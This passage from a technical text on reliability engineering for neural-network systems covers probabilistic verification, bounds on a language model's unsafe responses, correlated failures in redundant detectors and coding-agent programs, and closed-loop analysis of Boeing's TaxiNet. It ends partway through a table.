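Boetius and colleagues tested the limits of their program on networks that predict from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000. The program had to verify that the predictions favoured neither sex too strongly. It finished in less than 30 minutes with up to seven inputs, but exceeded the one-hour limit with eight. Network size made little difference, even with 10,000 neurons in one layer. However, the larger networks did not predict incomes any better, so their decision boundaries may have been no more complicated than those of the small ones.

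Later methods try to make better use of each cut. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses samples to locate the boundary and then divides the input space accordingly. The samples only guide the cuts, so the resulting range is still guaranteed. Like the best conventional verifiers, *BaB-prob* (2025) splits on values inside the network instead of on the inputs. Boetius and colleagues had considered this promising but difficult, because the resulting regions are no longer boxes and calculating their probabilities takes a lot of computation.

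None of this makes the calculation feasible for camera images. An image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 inputs, and cutting each of them in half once would produce 2^784 boxes, a number with 237 digits. Even with unlimited computing time, the engineer would need a probability for every box of pixel values and the missing specification, a rule that determines which boxes show a hand.

A more practical option is a generator network like the one in the competition's road-scene problem, which has only as many inputs as ACAS Xu. For the arm, the inputs might be the position of the hand and the brightness of the lamps. The property is then easy to write down because the engineer knows where the generator has put the hand. The factory can also measure how often each brightness occurs. However, the bound covers only hands that look the way the generator draws them.

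### Bounds for a language model's responses

A language model has far too many possible prompts for such boxes, but for a single prompt its weights determine the probability of every response. The model generates a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token and draws one according to these probabilities. The probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so nobody has to assume a distribution over responses.

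*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) uses this to bound the probability that a response has a given property. Its program builds a tree of partial responses, and a separate checker decides whether a complete response is allowed. The lower limit is the total probability of the responses the checker has allowed, and the upper limit is one minus the total probability of those it has rejected. The gap between the limits is the total probability of everything still unresolved, as with undecided boxes.

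BEAVER always continues with the most probable unresolved branch. Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no other order resolves every branch above a chosen probability with fewer runs of the model. In their illustration, a user asks for a command that lists all files in a directory, and the checker rejects any response that contains one of several dangerous commands. The first run gives the opening "ls" a probability of 0.60, "echo" 0.15, "rm" (which deletes files) 0.12, and three other options 0.13 in total. The limits then close in as BEAVER completes the most probable responses:

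| Response | Probability | Verdict | Probability of an allowed response |
|---|---|---|---|
| `ls -la` | 0.30 | Allowed | 0.30 to 1.00 |
| `ls` | 0.18 | Allowed | 0.48 to 1.00 |
| `echo ~` | 0.10 | Allowed | 0.58 to 1.00 |
| `rm -rf /home` | 0.09 | Rejected | 0.58 to 0.91 |

BEAVER stops here, after eight runs, because no remaining branch has a probability above the chosen tolerance of 0.08. The remaining branches have a combined probability of 0.33. If the checker can reject a response as soon as a dangerous command appears, BEAVER can discard the whole "rm" branch and a similar one at once, which lowers the upper limit to 0.83.

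Wadhwa and colleagues analysed five models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, far more than the networks in the verification competition have. Analysing one prompt took about two minutes. Responses were at most 16 tokens long in the tests for revealing email addresses and at most 32 in the tests for insecure code and toxic text. The number of branches grows quickly as responses get longer.

On prompts designed to provoke toxic text, the average limits on the probability of a non-toxic response from the largest model, Llama-3.3-70B, were 2% and 24%. A sampling method with the same budget used more than four times as many runs of the model and gave average limits of 1% and 97%. However, that method counted only the probabilities of the distinct responses it had drawn, and an ordinary confidence bound makes much better use of samples. BEAVER's average of 511 runs per prompt would be enough to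 generate about 16 full-length responses. If all 16 were toxic, the 95% interval for the probability of a non-toxic response would run from 0 to 21%. That is about as narrow as BEAVER's range, so BEAVER's advantage is again that its limits are certain.

Limits about 20 percentage points apart can show that a prompt is dangerous, but to show that at most one response in 1,000 fails, BEAVER would have to resolve at least 99.9% of the probability. A related method in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) calculates only a lower limit on the probability of harmful text, so it can never show that a prompt is safe.

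The bounds also depend on the checker. For toxicity, the checker is a learned classifier, Detoxify, so BEAVER bounds the probability that Detoxify accepts the response. If Detoxify misses an insult, the calculation counts it as harmless. Calculating the bounds requires access to the model's token probabilities, and the bounds apply only if responses are sampled from those probabilities unchanged, because a different sampling setting changes the probability of every response.

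To extend the analysis from single prompts to a model in use, Wadhwa and colleagues draw 300 prompts at random for each task and calculate a Clopper-Pearson interval for the share that is risky. A prompt is risky if the probability that a response violates the property is above 10%. With 95% confidence, at least 42% of the prompts designed to extract email addresses are risky for each of the five models. Unlike a bound for a single prompt, a claim about many prompts is subject to sampling error. It also depends on the operational profile, because most users never send a prompt of this kind.

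## From bounds on components to bounds on the whole system

A bound on the failure probability of the arm's network covers only one part of the arm. The arm also has brakes and conventional software, may use several networks that vote, and has to work for years in changing light. To bound the failure probability of the whole arm, the engineer has to combine what is known about the parts, and the resulting bound may be too wide to support any decision. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a National Science Foundation workshop organised by the computer scientist Rajeev Alur, lists this among the field's difficulties, noting that probabilistic guarantees are hard to integrate when a larger system mixes AI with traditional software.

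### Intervals instead of single numbers

The arm's estimated pfd of 0.0092 was based on a single failure probability for each of four conditions. Suppose the tests support only an interval for each of these probabilities.

| Condition | Share of demands | Failure probability | Contribution to pfd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare hand, day lighting | 0.70 | 0 to 0.003 | 0 to 0.0021 |
| Gloved hand, day lighting | 0.15 | 0.004 to 0.02 | 0.0006 to 0.0030 |
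| Bare hand, night lighting | 0.10 | 0.01 to 0.04 | 0.0010 to 0.0040 |
| Gloved hand, night lighting | 0.05 | 0.06 to 0.16 | 0.0030 to 0.0080 |

The pfd is lowest when all four failure probabilities are at their lower limits and highest when all are at their upper limits, so it lies between 0.0046 and 0.0171. A factory that tolerates a pfd of at most 0.01 cannot yet tell whether the arm is good enough, although the point estimate is within that limit. Gloved hands at night make up only 5% of the demands but account for 40% of the gap between the lower and upper limits on the pfd, so further tests in that condition would narrow that gap most.

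The shares are uncertain too. Suppose the engineer knows only that they add up to 1 and that, in the order of the table, they lie between 0.60 and 0.80, 0.10 and 0.20, 0.05 and 0.15, and 0.02 and 0.10. Finding the highest possible pfd is now a linear programme, which means maximising a weighted sum subject to limits on other weighted sums. Computers can solve linear programmes with thousands of unknowns, but this one is small enough to solve by hand.

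Start with every share at its minimum. These add up to 0.77, which leaves 0.23 to distribute. For the upper limit, the worst condition comes first. Gloved hands at night take 0.08 and reach their maximum of 0.10, bare hands at night take 0.10 and reach 0.15, and the last 0.05 goes to gloved hands by day. With the highest failure probabilities, the pfd is

0.60 × 0.003 + 0.15 × 0.02 + 0.15 × 0.04 + 0.10 × 0.16 = 0.0268

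Applying the same procedure with the safest condition first gives a lower limit of 0.0022. The upper limit is now 12 times the lower one, compared with less than 4 times when the shares were fixed.

If the intervals come from tests, each may be wrong. With four intervals at 95% confidence, the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 20%. The engineer can instead calculate each at 98.75%. The four error probabilities of 1.25% then add up to 5%, so all four intervals are correct with at least 95% confidence, even if the tests influenced one another. If the shares also come from counts, the error probabilities of their intervals must be included in the same 5%. This precaution requires fairly little extra testing. If no failures occur, reaching the same upper limit takes about 46% more tests at 98.75% than at 95%. With a hundred intervals instead of four, it would take about two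 and a half times as many tests as at 95%.

### Components that fail together

The four conditions are mutually exclusive, so their contributions can be added. Components can fail at the same time, and the engineer may not know how often this happens.

When a system needs every component to work, assuming that the components fail independently hardly changes the bound. If the network misses a hand with probability at most 0.01 and the brakes fail with probability at most 0.001, the probability that at least one fails is at most 0.011, however the failures are related. Assuming independence would lower this bound only to 0.01099.

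Redundant components are a different matter. Suppose three networks vote, and each misses 1% of hands. The arm fails to stop if at least two of them miss the same hand. If their misses are independent, the probability of this is

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

If nothing is known about the dependence between the networks' misses, the probability of a wrong vote can be anything from 0 to 0.015. Suppose there are 10,000 hands and each network misses 100 of them, for a total of 300 misses. A wrong vote requires at least two misses, so there can be at most 150 wrong votes, or 1.5%. There are exactly 150 if the first and second networks miss the same 50 hands, the first and third another 50, and the second and third another 50.

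The upper limit is therefore higher than the 1% failure rate of a single network. In each of the 150 cases, two wrong networks outvote the correct one. Three identical copies of one network would be no more reliable than a single copy, but they would fail on only 1% of hands.

Making the arm stop whenever any of the three networks reports a hand removes this danger. The arm then misses a hand only when all three networks miss it, which can't happen more often than any one network misses a hand. This rule causes more needless stops, but the arm misses at most 1% of hands, without any assumption about dependence. An engineer who wants to keep the majority vote can test how often each pair of networks misses the same hand. If every pair does so on at most 0.1% of hands, the vote fails on at most 0.3%.

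### How much redundant components depend on one another

Measurements suggest that neither independence nor the worst case is realistic. *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (Nagao and Machida, 2026) compares object detectors on images from a driving simulator and calculates two limits from their individual results. The lower limit is the average share of objects in an image that all detectors get right, and the upper limit is the average share that at least one gets right. A voting rule cannot recover an object that every detector got wrong, and it will not discard one that all got right, so the group's reliability lies between these limits whichever rule the engineer chooses.

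| Group | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| One detector | 0.806 | 0.806 |
| Three different detectors | 0.700 | 0.932 |
| Five different detectors | 0.628 | 0.956 |
| One detector with five cameras | 0.687 | 0.903 |

Adding detectors increases both the possible improvement and the possible harm. The limits apply to one set of simulated images and include no margin for sampling error.

Detectors of similar design share more of their errors. Two versions of the YOLO detector, v5n and v8n, were both wrong on 15.6% of objects, while the less closely related detectors FCOS and SSD were both wrong on 7.1%. With the same error rates but independent errors, the two detectors in either pair would have both been wrong on only about 4% of objects.

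The benefit of voting varied accordingly. On a standard accuracy score from 0 to 1, the best single detector reached 0.588, and a vote among four different detectors reached 0.609. When one detector was run on five cameras, the combined result was worse under every voting rule than the 0.522 it scored with the centre camera alone. That comparison is somewhat unfair to the outer cameras, because Nagao and Machida scored them on the objects visible from the centre.

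Engineers can also use several independently written versions of the conventional software, which AI coding agents have made cheap to produce. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers independently write the same program for a missile-launch decision. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with coding agents, using 23 models and three programming languages. Of the 69 programs they produced, 48 passed an entrance test of 200 cases. On 429 of a million random inputs, at least two programs failed, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent.

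Many of these programs contained the same mistake. The specification requires each program to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Agents from different companies, using different programming languages, wrote programs that calculated the circle passing through the three points, although a smaller circle can sometimes contain them.

Ron and colleagues then formed all 17,296 possible groups of three programs and let each group vote. Their results make it possible to compare both extreme assumptions with reality:

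| Basis | Average failures per group in a million inputs |
|---|---|
| Independent failures | about 0.3 |
| Measured | 131 |
| Upper limit for unknown dependence | 581 |

The first figure is the 115 expected coincidences divided by the 1,128 pairs of programs, then multiplied by the three pairs in each group. The last is half the sum of the three programs' average failure counts, by the same argument as for the networks. Assuming independence would have understated the failures by a factor of more than 400. The upper limit was about four times the actual number, but an engineer who relied on it would not have overstated the system's reliability.

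Voting was still worthwhile, since a single program failed on 387 inputs on average. The worst program failed on 10,469 inputs and the worst group on 419, because two correct programs outvote one that makes an unusual error. Voting cannot correct an error that two members share.

The gain was smaller in a study of 224 programming problems. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found that voting among three programs raised the share of fully correct results from 0.88 to 0.90, and voting among five raised it to 0.91. The gain was less than half of what they would expect if failures were independent, and about a quarter when all the programs came from the same model. Varying the prompts hardly helped. Failures coincided more strongly on extreme inputs, such as the largest permitted values, where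 an independent check would be most useful.

No combination of models was more reliable than the best single model, GPT-OSS, which was fully correct on 98% of the problems. The study counts only programs that had already passed three basic tests. An engineer with the budget for three networks might therefore do better to buy one good one, and should at least measure the alternatives before concluding that voting improves reliability.

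### A thousand steps

Systems that act continuously also face repeated chances to fail. Suppose a vehicle follows a painted line with the help of a camera, and at each step the network misjudges its position with probability at most 0.001. If every misjudgement caused an accident, the bound for 1,000 steps would be the sum of 1,000 such probabilities, which is 1 and tells the engineer nothing. If the errors are independent, the bound is

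1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

This formula holds if the probability of an error is at most 0.001 at every step, whatever happened before. That condition is weaker than full independence but still hard to ensure, because fog that causes an error at one step will usually still be there at the next.

Both bounds are also too pessimistic, because one wrong judgement rarely causes an accident. The vehicle drifts a little, the camera takes another image, and the controller corrects the course. To account for this, the engineer has to analyse the closed loop, in which the network's output affects the vehicle's movement and the movement affects the next image.

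An interval Markov model does this with states and transitions, like the model of the arm's software, but gives each transition a range of probabilities. The vehicle might have three states: on course, off course and accident. At each step it goes off course with probability 0.0005 to 0.001. From there, it has an accident with probability 0.02 to 0.05 and otherwise returns to course. The second range is much higher because whatever caused the network's error may still be in view. Over 1,000 steps, the probability of an accident now lies between about 0.01 and 0.05, far below 0.63.

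A program calculates the upper limit backwards from the last step. For each state, it gives the most dangerous next state as much probability as the ranges allow, using the danger already calculated for the remaining steps. When there are several possible next states, each choice is a small linear programme like the one for the arm's shares. The worst values may differ from step to step, so the bound still holds if the probabilities drift within their ranges. It does not cover a model that leaves out something important, such as fog that lasts for 50 steps.

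### An aircraft on a taxiway

Boeing's experimental system TaxiNet steers an aircraft along the centre line of a taxiway. A 24-layer neural network estimates from a camera image how far the aircraft is from the line and in which direction it points. A conventional controller then steers the aircraft straight ahead, left or right. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the line and within 35 degrees of its direction.

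*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) avoids modelling every possible image by replacing the camera and the network with two tables of probabilities. It divides the taxiway into five strips and the headings into three ranges, and counts how often the network confused one strip or range with another on 11,108 images from Boeing. For example, of 7,035 images in which the aircraft pointed straight ahead, the network classified 4,748 correctly and 2,139 as pointing left. The tables, the controller and a simple model of the aircraft's movement form a Markov chain whose size depends on the number of strips and heading ranges, not on the size of the network.

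According to the published probabilities, when the aircraft is in the centre and points straight ahead, the network gets the position right with probability 0.842 and the heading right with probability 0.675. The model treats the two errors as independent to keep the chain simple, so at least one estimate is wrong 43% of the time. But some wrong estimates are harmless. If the network places the aircraft on the right and pointing left, the controller still steers straight ahead, which is correct.

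The controller wrongly turns right with a probability of 27%. The aircraft is then on the right and points right, but it exceeds the permitted angle only if the next command is another right turn, which has a probability of 3.7%. The first command is less likely to be a left turn, and a second left turn almost never follows. The probability of turning too far within two steps is therefore about 1%, which is far below 43% but would still be alarming in a real aircraft.

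Păsăreanu and colleagues also tested a guard that checks the network's internal activity for patterns associated with mistakes. If an image fails the check, the system takes another, and after a set number of failures in a row it aborts and can, for example, alert an operator. About 82% of the images pass, and the network is more accurate on these, which lowers the calculated probability of an error. In the model, three successive images all fail the check with a probability of about 0.6%. That figure assumes that each new image has the same chance of passing as the first, which is doubtful when the images show the same wet taxiway a moment apart.

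The probabilities in the tables are point estimates, so the researchers used a tool called FACT to turn the counts into a confidence interval for the whole system. This calculation could not finish within two hours for more than 4 steps, whereas a calculation with point estimates took less than a tenth of a second for 30 steps. The researchers also left out every transition that did not occur in the data. In 2,101 images of an aircraft pointing left, the network never classified it as pointing right, but the 95% upper limit on the probability of that mistake is still about 0.14%. Treating such a mistake as impossible may make the interval too narrow, particularly if rare confusion between left and right sends the aircraft off the taxiway.

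### Safety when any estimate may be wrong

In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023), Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues analyse the same system without probabilities, allowing the network to report any estimate, however wrong. They first confirm that the controller keeps the aircraft safe if every estimate is right. A program then searches for all the sequences of estimates for which the aircraft stays safe. This set is called the weakest assumption because it restricts the network's estimates no more than safety requires.

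Three strips and three headings give nine possible estimates. When the aircraft is in the right-hand strip and points right, only a left turn keeps it safe, and three of the nine estimates lead the controller to turn left. The network can safely give any of the three, even though two are wrong. When the aircraft is in the same strip but points straight ahead, six of the nine are acceptable. Boeing's engineers could use such rules as requirements for the network.

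Nobody can prove that the network always meets these requirements on real images. Păsăreanu and colleagues suggest a monitor that follows the network's estimates while the aircraft moves and switches to a safe state as soon as the sequence of estimates leaves the permitted set. Because the monitor does not know the true position, it has to be stricter than the rules above and allow only sequences whose safety can be established from the estimates alone. It is still much smaller than the model of the controller and aircraft, with 7 states compared with 99 for the nine estimates, and 301 compared with 92,709 for 101 strips. A laptop calculated the larger monitor in 82 seconds.

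This guarantee depends on the model of the aircraft's movement and on the existence of a safe state, but not on the light, the weather or the images that Boeing collected. A safe state is easier to provide on a taxiway than in the air. The drawback is that the monitor can interrupt taxiing. A monitor that stopped the aircraft every few metres would satisfy the proof, so the researchers also used the tables of probabilities to calculate how often theirs would intervene.

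In her lecture slides *Compositional Verification and Runtime Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, which present both analyses, Păsăreanu considers the objection that the images may not be representative. She answers that a system should be safe at least in the average case. This makes the probabilistic analysis a reasonable way to reject a design but a much weaker way to accept one.

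### When the light changes

TaxiNet estimates the heading correctly in 91% of bright images but only 54% of dark ones. In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) therefore make separate tables for bright and dark conditions and divide a journey into 20-step scenarios, each with constant light.

The summary calculated for each scenario contains, for every starting position, the probability of an error within the 20 steps and the probability of ending in each position. Multiplying two summaries gives the summary of a longer journey. The overall probability of an error is a sum over the starting positions, weighted by the probability of each, so a linear programme can find the worst distribution of starting positions that the engineer considers possible. The following results assume that the aircraft starts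 in the centre and pointing straight ahead with at least 90% probability.

| Light in the first and second 20 steps | Highest probability of an error |
|---|---|
| Bright, bright | 0.030 |
| Bright, dark | 0.323 |
| Dark, bright | 0.368 |
| Dark, dark | 0.551 |
| One table for all images | 0.307 |

The single table overstates the danger tenfold on a bright day and badly understates it in the dark. Using it amounts to assuming that the light changes at random at every step, which is the same mistake as averaging the arm's conditions before calculating the effect of a second look.

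If the engineer doesn't know how long the journey will be or how the light will change, a proof rule can help. The engineer needs a condition on the starting positions and a number ε for which two things hold in every scenario. An aircraft that starts under the condition has an error with probability at most ε, and if it has no error, it ends in a state that again meets the condition. For k scenarios in any order, the probability of an error is then at most

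1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ

This is the formula for independent errors, but here it does not require assuming that the scenarios are independent. The condition guarantees that each scenario starts as favourably as the first, and a program checks this automatically.

In bright light, ε is 0.01, and the rule gives a bound of about 10% for ten scenarios and 63% for a hundred. For any mixture of bright and dark scenarios, Watson and colleagues use an ε of 0.306, which gives a bound of 97% for ten scenarios. That bound is valid but too high to be useful in practice, and it would be better to keep such an aircraft off dark taxiways.

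The rule is more informative for a simulated racing car that detects the track walls with a laser scanner. On straight segments, the bound is zero for a track of any length. For tracks with straight segments and right turns, ε is 0.13, and adding left turns raises it to 0.74. The designer could allow the car on clockwise circuits while improving its left turns. Watson and colleagues warn that their models are highly simplified and that the figures should be treated with caution, so the comparison between left and right turns is more useful than either number.

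The rule extends a bound to journeys of any length, but its tables still contain point estimates. Even the zero for straight segments is an estimate, because a mistake that never appeared in the samples could still be possible. To get a confidence bound for a long journey, the engineer would have to put an interval around every entry. The two tables in the first TaxiNet study have 34 entries, so each interval would need a confidence of about 99.85% for all of them to hold at once with 95% confidence. Calculating backwards through an interval Markov model would be fast enough for long journeys, but it would allow every entry to take its worst value at every step. With a network that misreads a straight heading a third of the time, the bound would probably approach 1 again.

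## Combining proofs and tests in one reliability bound

If a verifier has proved that the arm's network detects every hand in some large set of inputs, the engineer gains nothing by testing it there. The engineer can focus tests on the remaining inputs, and a short calculation then combines the proof and the test results into one bound. This bound can be much lower than the same number of tests would support alone if the proof covers most of the inputs the network receives in use.

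### Testing only what the proof leaves open

Suppose the network is small enough to verify, every entry of a hand reaches it as a single input, and the brakes and conventional software never fail. The verified region contains the inputs for which the verifier has proved that the network reports the hand. Let V be the region's share of the operational profile and q the failure probability on demands outside it. Inside the region F(x) is zero for every demand, so only the outside contributes to the pfd:

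pfd = (1 − V) × q

The engineer knows neither V nor q exactly, but can establish that V is at least v and q is at most u. Therefore

pfd ≤ (1 − v) × u

With v = 0.90 and u = 0.001, the pfd is at most 0.0001. If each of the two limits holds with 97.5% confidence, the chance that at least one is wrong is at most 5%, so the bound holds with 95% confidence.

Establishing u takes about 3,700 failure-free tests on demands from outside the region. Without a proof, the same bound takes about 30,000 across the whole profile. The saving depends heavily on the size of the region:

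| Share of the profile in the region (v) | Failure probability allowed outside (u) | Failure-free tests for a pfd of 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| No proof | 0.0001 | 29,956 |
| 10% | 0.00011 | 33,199 |
| 50% | 0.0002 | 18,443 |
| 90% | 0.001 | 3,688 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 368 |

A proven region that holds 10% of the profile requires more tests than having no proof, because the engineer has to use half of the permitted 5% error probability for the estimate of v. The region reduces the number of tests only if it holds more than about 19% of the profile.

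Estimating v is easy because nobody has to judge whether the network's answers were right. The engineer records hands entering the workspace while the arm is switched off and checks which recordings lie in the region. For a network that sorts images, unlabelled images are enough. If 9,100 of 10,000 randomly drawn inputs lie in the region, its share is at least 90.4% with 97.5% confidence.

The engineer may not be able to produce demands outside the region on purpose. Waiting for 3,688 of them to occur would take about 37,000 entries, more than the plain test would need. In that case, it is simpler and better to record 29,956 entries drawn from the profile, rely on the proof for the roughly 27,000 inside the region, and test the network on the other 3,000 or so. If the network passes all of these tests, the ordinary 95% bound of 0.0001 applies without an estimate of v.

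When a verifier has calculated a bound by splitting the input space, similar reasoning can narrow it. After two rounds in the earlier example with 100 boxes, 3% of the profile lay in bad boxes and 1.5% in undecided ones, so the upper limit was 0.045. If 29 random tests in the undecided boxes produce no failure, the failure probability there is at most 0.1 with 95% confidence, and the upper limit falls to 0.03 + 0.015 × 0.1 = 0.0315.

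A proof about the network does not cover the brakes. If the brakes fail on one demand in 1,000, they fail at that rate inside the verified region too, so the arm's pfd cannot be lower than 0.001.

### Consistent answers and correct answers

The formula requires a proof that the network is right, but most proofs about image networks concern robustness. Around an unlabelled image, such a proof shows only that the network's answer stays the same, and that answer may be wrong, such as "no hand" when a hand is present. The failure probability inside the region could therefore be anything from 0 to 1. The engineer then gains nothing from the proof and still has to test the whole profile.

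A proof of robustness around an image also proves correctness if a person has confirmed that the image shows a hand, the system classifies it as a hand, and tiny changes cannot turn it into an image of something else. But the proof covers only tiny changes, so hardly any future photograph of a hand will fall inside the region, and v will be close to zero.

### A failure rate for every cell

Dong and colleagues' reliability assessment model divides the input space into small cells, estimates how often the network errs in each, and weights the results by the operational profile. It does not require a proof for each region. They demonstrate it on a task set by Siemens Mobility, in which a network classifies points in a square into two kinds, which might stand for red and green traffic lights.

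1. Choose cells so small that each should contain points of only one kind. The smallest distance between points with different labels suggested a side of 0.004, which gives 250 × 250 cells.
2. Estimate each cell's share of the operational profile. A standard smoothing method spreads every recorded point over its surroundings, so cells without any data also receive a small probability.
3. Estimate the failure probability in each cell by running the network on random points there and counting wrong answers.
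4. Multiply each cell's failure probability by its share, and add up the products. The uncertainties of the separate estimates give a variance for the total, from which the model calculates an upper limit.

The third step requires the right answer for each cell. If all the data in a cell have the same label, the model uses that label. If the labels differ, the model conservatively counts the network as always failing there. If the cell is empty, the model uses a majority vote among the network's own answers, which assumes that the network does better than guessing in every cell.

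This vote brings back the confusion of consistency with correctness. A network that gives the same wrong answer throughout an empty cell wins the vote, and the model records no failures. The published results suggest that this may matter:

| Data set | Error on test data | Unweighted average over cells | Weighted by the profile | Upper limit (97.5%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens task | 1.80% | 0.30% | 0.49% | 0.49% |
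| Sparse artificial data | 8.00% | 0.80% | 0.83% | 0.83% |
| Dense artificial data | 0.79% | 0.47% | 0.52% | 0.53% |

The weighting works as intended on the Siemens task, where the network errs mostly near the middle of the square. Points are also most common there, so the weighted average is higher than the plain one. But all the upper limits lie below the error on the test data, in one case by a factor of almost ten. If the test data follow the operational profile, as the model assumes of its data, the test error estimates the same quantity directly. Robustness alone therefore cannot explain the low averages, which Dong and colleagues take as a sign that the networks are robust.

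The upper limits also look too close to the estimates. The formula adds 1.96 standard deviations to each estimate, but the published limits exceed the estimates by about 1.96 times the figures in the variance column. Either that column holds standard deviations, or the limits are too low. If the 0.000004 listed for the Siemens task is a variance, the task's limit would be 0.88% instead of 0.49%.

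A verifier can replace random sampling in the third step. If it proves the network correct on 80% of a cell, the engineer can assume failure on the other 20%, provided that inputs are evenly spread within the cell. This works well with two inputs, where a verified square with sides 90% as long as the cell's covers 81% of the cell. For an image with 784 pixels, a verified region with sides of 90% covers only 0.9⁷⁸⁴ of the cell, or about 10⁻³⁶. Even with sides of 99%, it would cover only 0.04%.

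Images also have too many cells to examine one by one. Dong and colleagues first train a network that compresses each image into 8 or 16 numbers, and estimate the profile in terms of these numbers. They then sample a limited number of recorded images, estimate the network's failure probability on small random changes to each, and take a weighted average of these probabilities. Processing one image took 0.43 seconds for handwritten digits and 6.74 seconds for small colour photographs.

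Dong and colleagues tried this on a simulated underwater robot that has to recognise six objects, including a pipe, an oil barrel and its docking cage. A systematic search for hazards had shown how a wrong classification could lead the robot too close to equipment it was inspecting, so the estimated error rate could be used in a fault tree, a diagram for calculating how failures of parts combine into an accident. Training the network on deliberately disturbed images lowered the estimated error rate. On a real wheeled robot that reads five kinds of traffic sign, the same kind of training cut the detector's average precision from 0.98 to about 0.81. They warn that a loss this large can make a network less reliable even though it withstands disturbances better.

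The model's developers acknowledge several difficulties. Engineers have to learn the profile of a vast input space from sparse data, determine the correct output for unlabelled inputs, and decide how inputs are distributed within a cell. Errors may be too rare to find by ordinary sampling, and the sampled cells have to represent all the others. The model also treats the estimates for different cells as independent, which the developers call hard to justify in practice. For images, it ignores uncertainty in the profile and in each cell's failure rate. Its upper limit is therefore weaker than a confidence bound from random tests, which needs none of these assumptions about cells.

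### Proofs about a docking robot

The same weighted sum gives a more conservative estimate when proofs replace sampling within the cells. *Reachability Verification Based Reliability Assessment for Deep Reinforcement Learning Controlled Robotics* (Dong, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) applies it to an underwater robot that steers itself into a docking cage. A neural network trained by trial and error, with rewards for success, controls the robot. Here, each cell is a small set of starting states, large enough to cover the robot's sensor errors.

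For each cell, a program calculates a region that must contain the robot at the next time step, whichever state in the cell it started from. It repeats this until the end of the manoeuvre. If none of the regions touches the cage wall, every journey from that cell is safe. If one does, the cell counts as unsafe, although the robot may never actually hit the wall, because the regions include positions it could not reach.

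The property "do not hit the cage" avoids the problem of labels because it describes the task itself, and the program can check it without being given the correct steering command.

Errors in such a calculation add up from step to step. With an existing tool, POLAR, they grew so fast that almost every cell appeared unsafe. The researchers found that POLAR approximated many neurons whose behaviour over the relevant range was already known exactly. Skipping these approximations made the regions tighter and cut the average computing time from 129 seconds to 7.

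They then used data from a water tank to assess 500 starting states. The proofs gave a lower reliability than simulated journeys from single starting points did. Both figures were low, which the researchers attribute to training that rewarded fast docking more than safety.

Their figure is an estimate because it comes from a sample of starting states, but random starts could also provide v in the formula. If the program proved 450 of 500 randomly drawn starts safe, we could conclude with 97.5% confidence that at least 87% of all starts are safe, and therefore that the probability of a collision is at most 13%, even without testing the other starts. However, the proof needs a complete model of the robot and the water around it. Dong and colleagues name this requirement and the computing time for larger problems as the main limits.

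### From the network to the system

None of these figures is yet a bound for a whole system. *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (Zhao, 2025) reviews methods that estimate how likely a random disturbance is to change a network's answer, and discusses how the results could be used in a claim about a system. The disturbances would have to follow the operational profile, and a changed answer would have to count as an error only if it mattered to the system. The size of the disturbances should come from the system's specification, but robustness researchers often use a customary value.

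Most of the methods give a measure of confidence with each estimate. Carrying that uncertainty through a model of the whole system is harder, and Zhao considers it an open problem that needs case studies covering every step from the network to the safety claim.

Bensalem and colleagues propose a two-step method for this problem. Engineers analyse and test the whole system, including the interactions between its parts, and analyse the learned component in detail. They aim to guarantee, with a stated confidence, that the error rate stays below a stated limit. If the component's errors are independent of failures elsewhere, its overall error rate is enough. If they tend to coincide, as when fog affects both a camera and a laser scanner, engineers need a guarantee for the particular input.

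They do not expect a network to achieve this alone, so they add a monitor that runs beside it. The monitor groups examples by the patterns they produce inside the network and encloses each group in a box. It accepts a new input that falls in a box of correctly classified examples and rejects one that falls in a box of misclassified ones. Engineers would then need limits on the error rate in each box and on how many future inputs fall outside all the boxes.

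Bensalem and colleagues leave combining these limits to future work, but adding them gives a crude bound. Suppose the network errs on at most 0.1% of accepted inputs, and the monitor accepts at least 95% of all inputs. If the arm stops for every rejected input, it fails on at most 0.1% of demands, and up to 5% of inputs cause a stop. If it continues on rejected inputs, it could fail on up to 5.1% of demands.

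Setting the limit for each box may take a great deal of data. Hoeffding's inequality, one technique the paper mentions, would need about 1.5 million examples in a box to establish an error rate of at most 0.1% with 95% confidence, even if the network got them all right. The zero-failure formula would need 2,995 to establish the same limit. With either method, the examples should be new, because those used to draw the box will fit it too well.

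Behind the proposal lies a ranking of guarantees by strength:

| Guarantee | What it establishes | Judgement of Bensalem and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | No failure occurs | Infeasible, because the environment is too uncertain |
| Probabilistic | No failure occurs, with a stated probability | No practical method gives tight limits |
| Statistical | The error rate is below a limit, with a stated confidence | The realistic goal |

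These correspond roughly to a proof of no failure, a sound bound on a probability and a confidence bound. The judgement on probabilistic guarantees dates from 2023. Boetius and colleagues have since calculated fairly tight sound bounds for small networks, though not for cameras. A bound that combines proof and tests belongs in the bottom row, since v and u both come from samples. Even so, a confidence bound from the real factory may be more useful than a deterministic proof about a poor model of that factory.

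### The verified region as an observable factor

During operation, a verified region can also indicate which individual answers are trustworthy. Scheerer calls factors such as brightness and sensor noise weak properties, because they only make an error more or less likely. Being inside a precomputed verified region is a strong property, because the probability of a wrong prediction there is zero. An engineer could add this property to the sensitivity model as another factor with two values, inside and outside.

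Applied to the arm's four conditions, with invented shares for the region, this gives:

| Condition | Share of demands | Part outside the region | Failure probability outside | Contribution to pfd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare hand, day lighting | 0.70 | 5% | 0.02 | 0.0007 |
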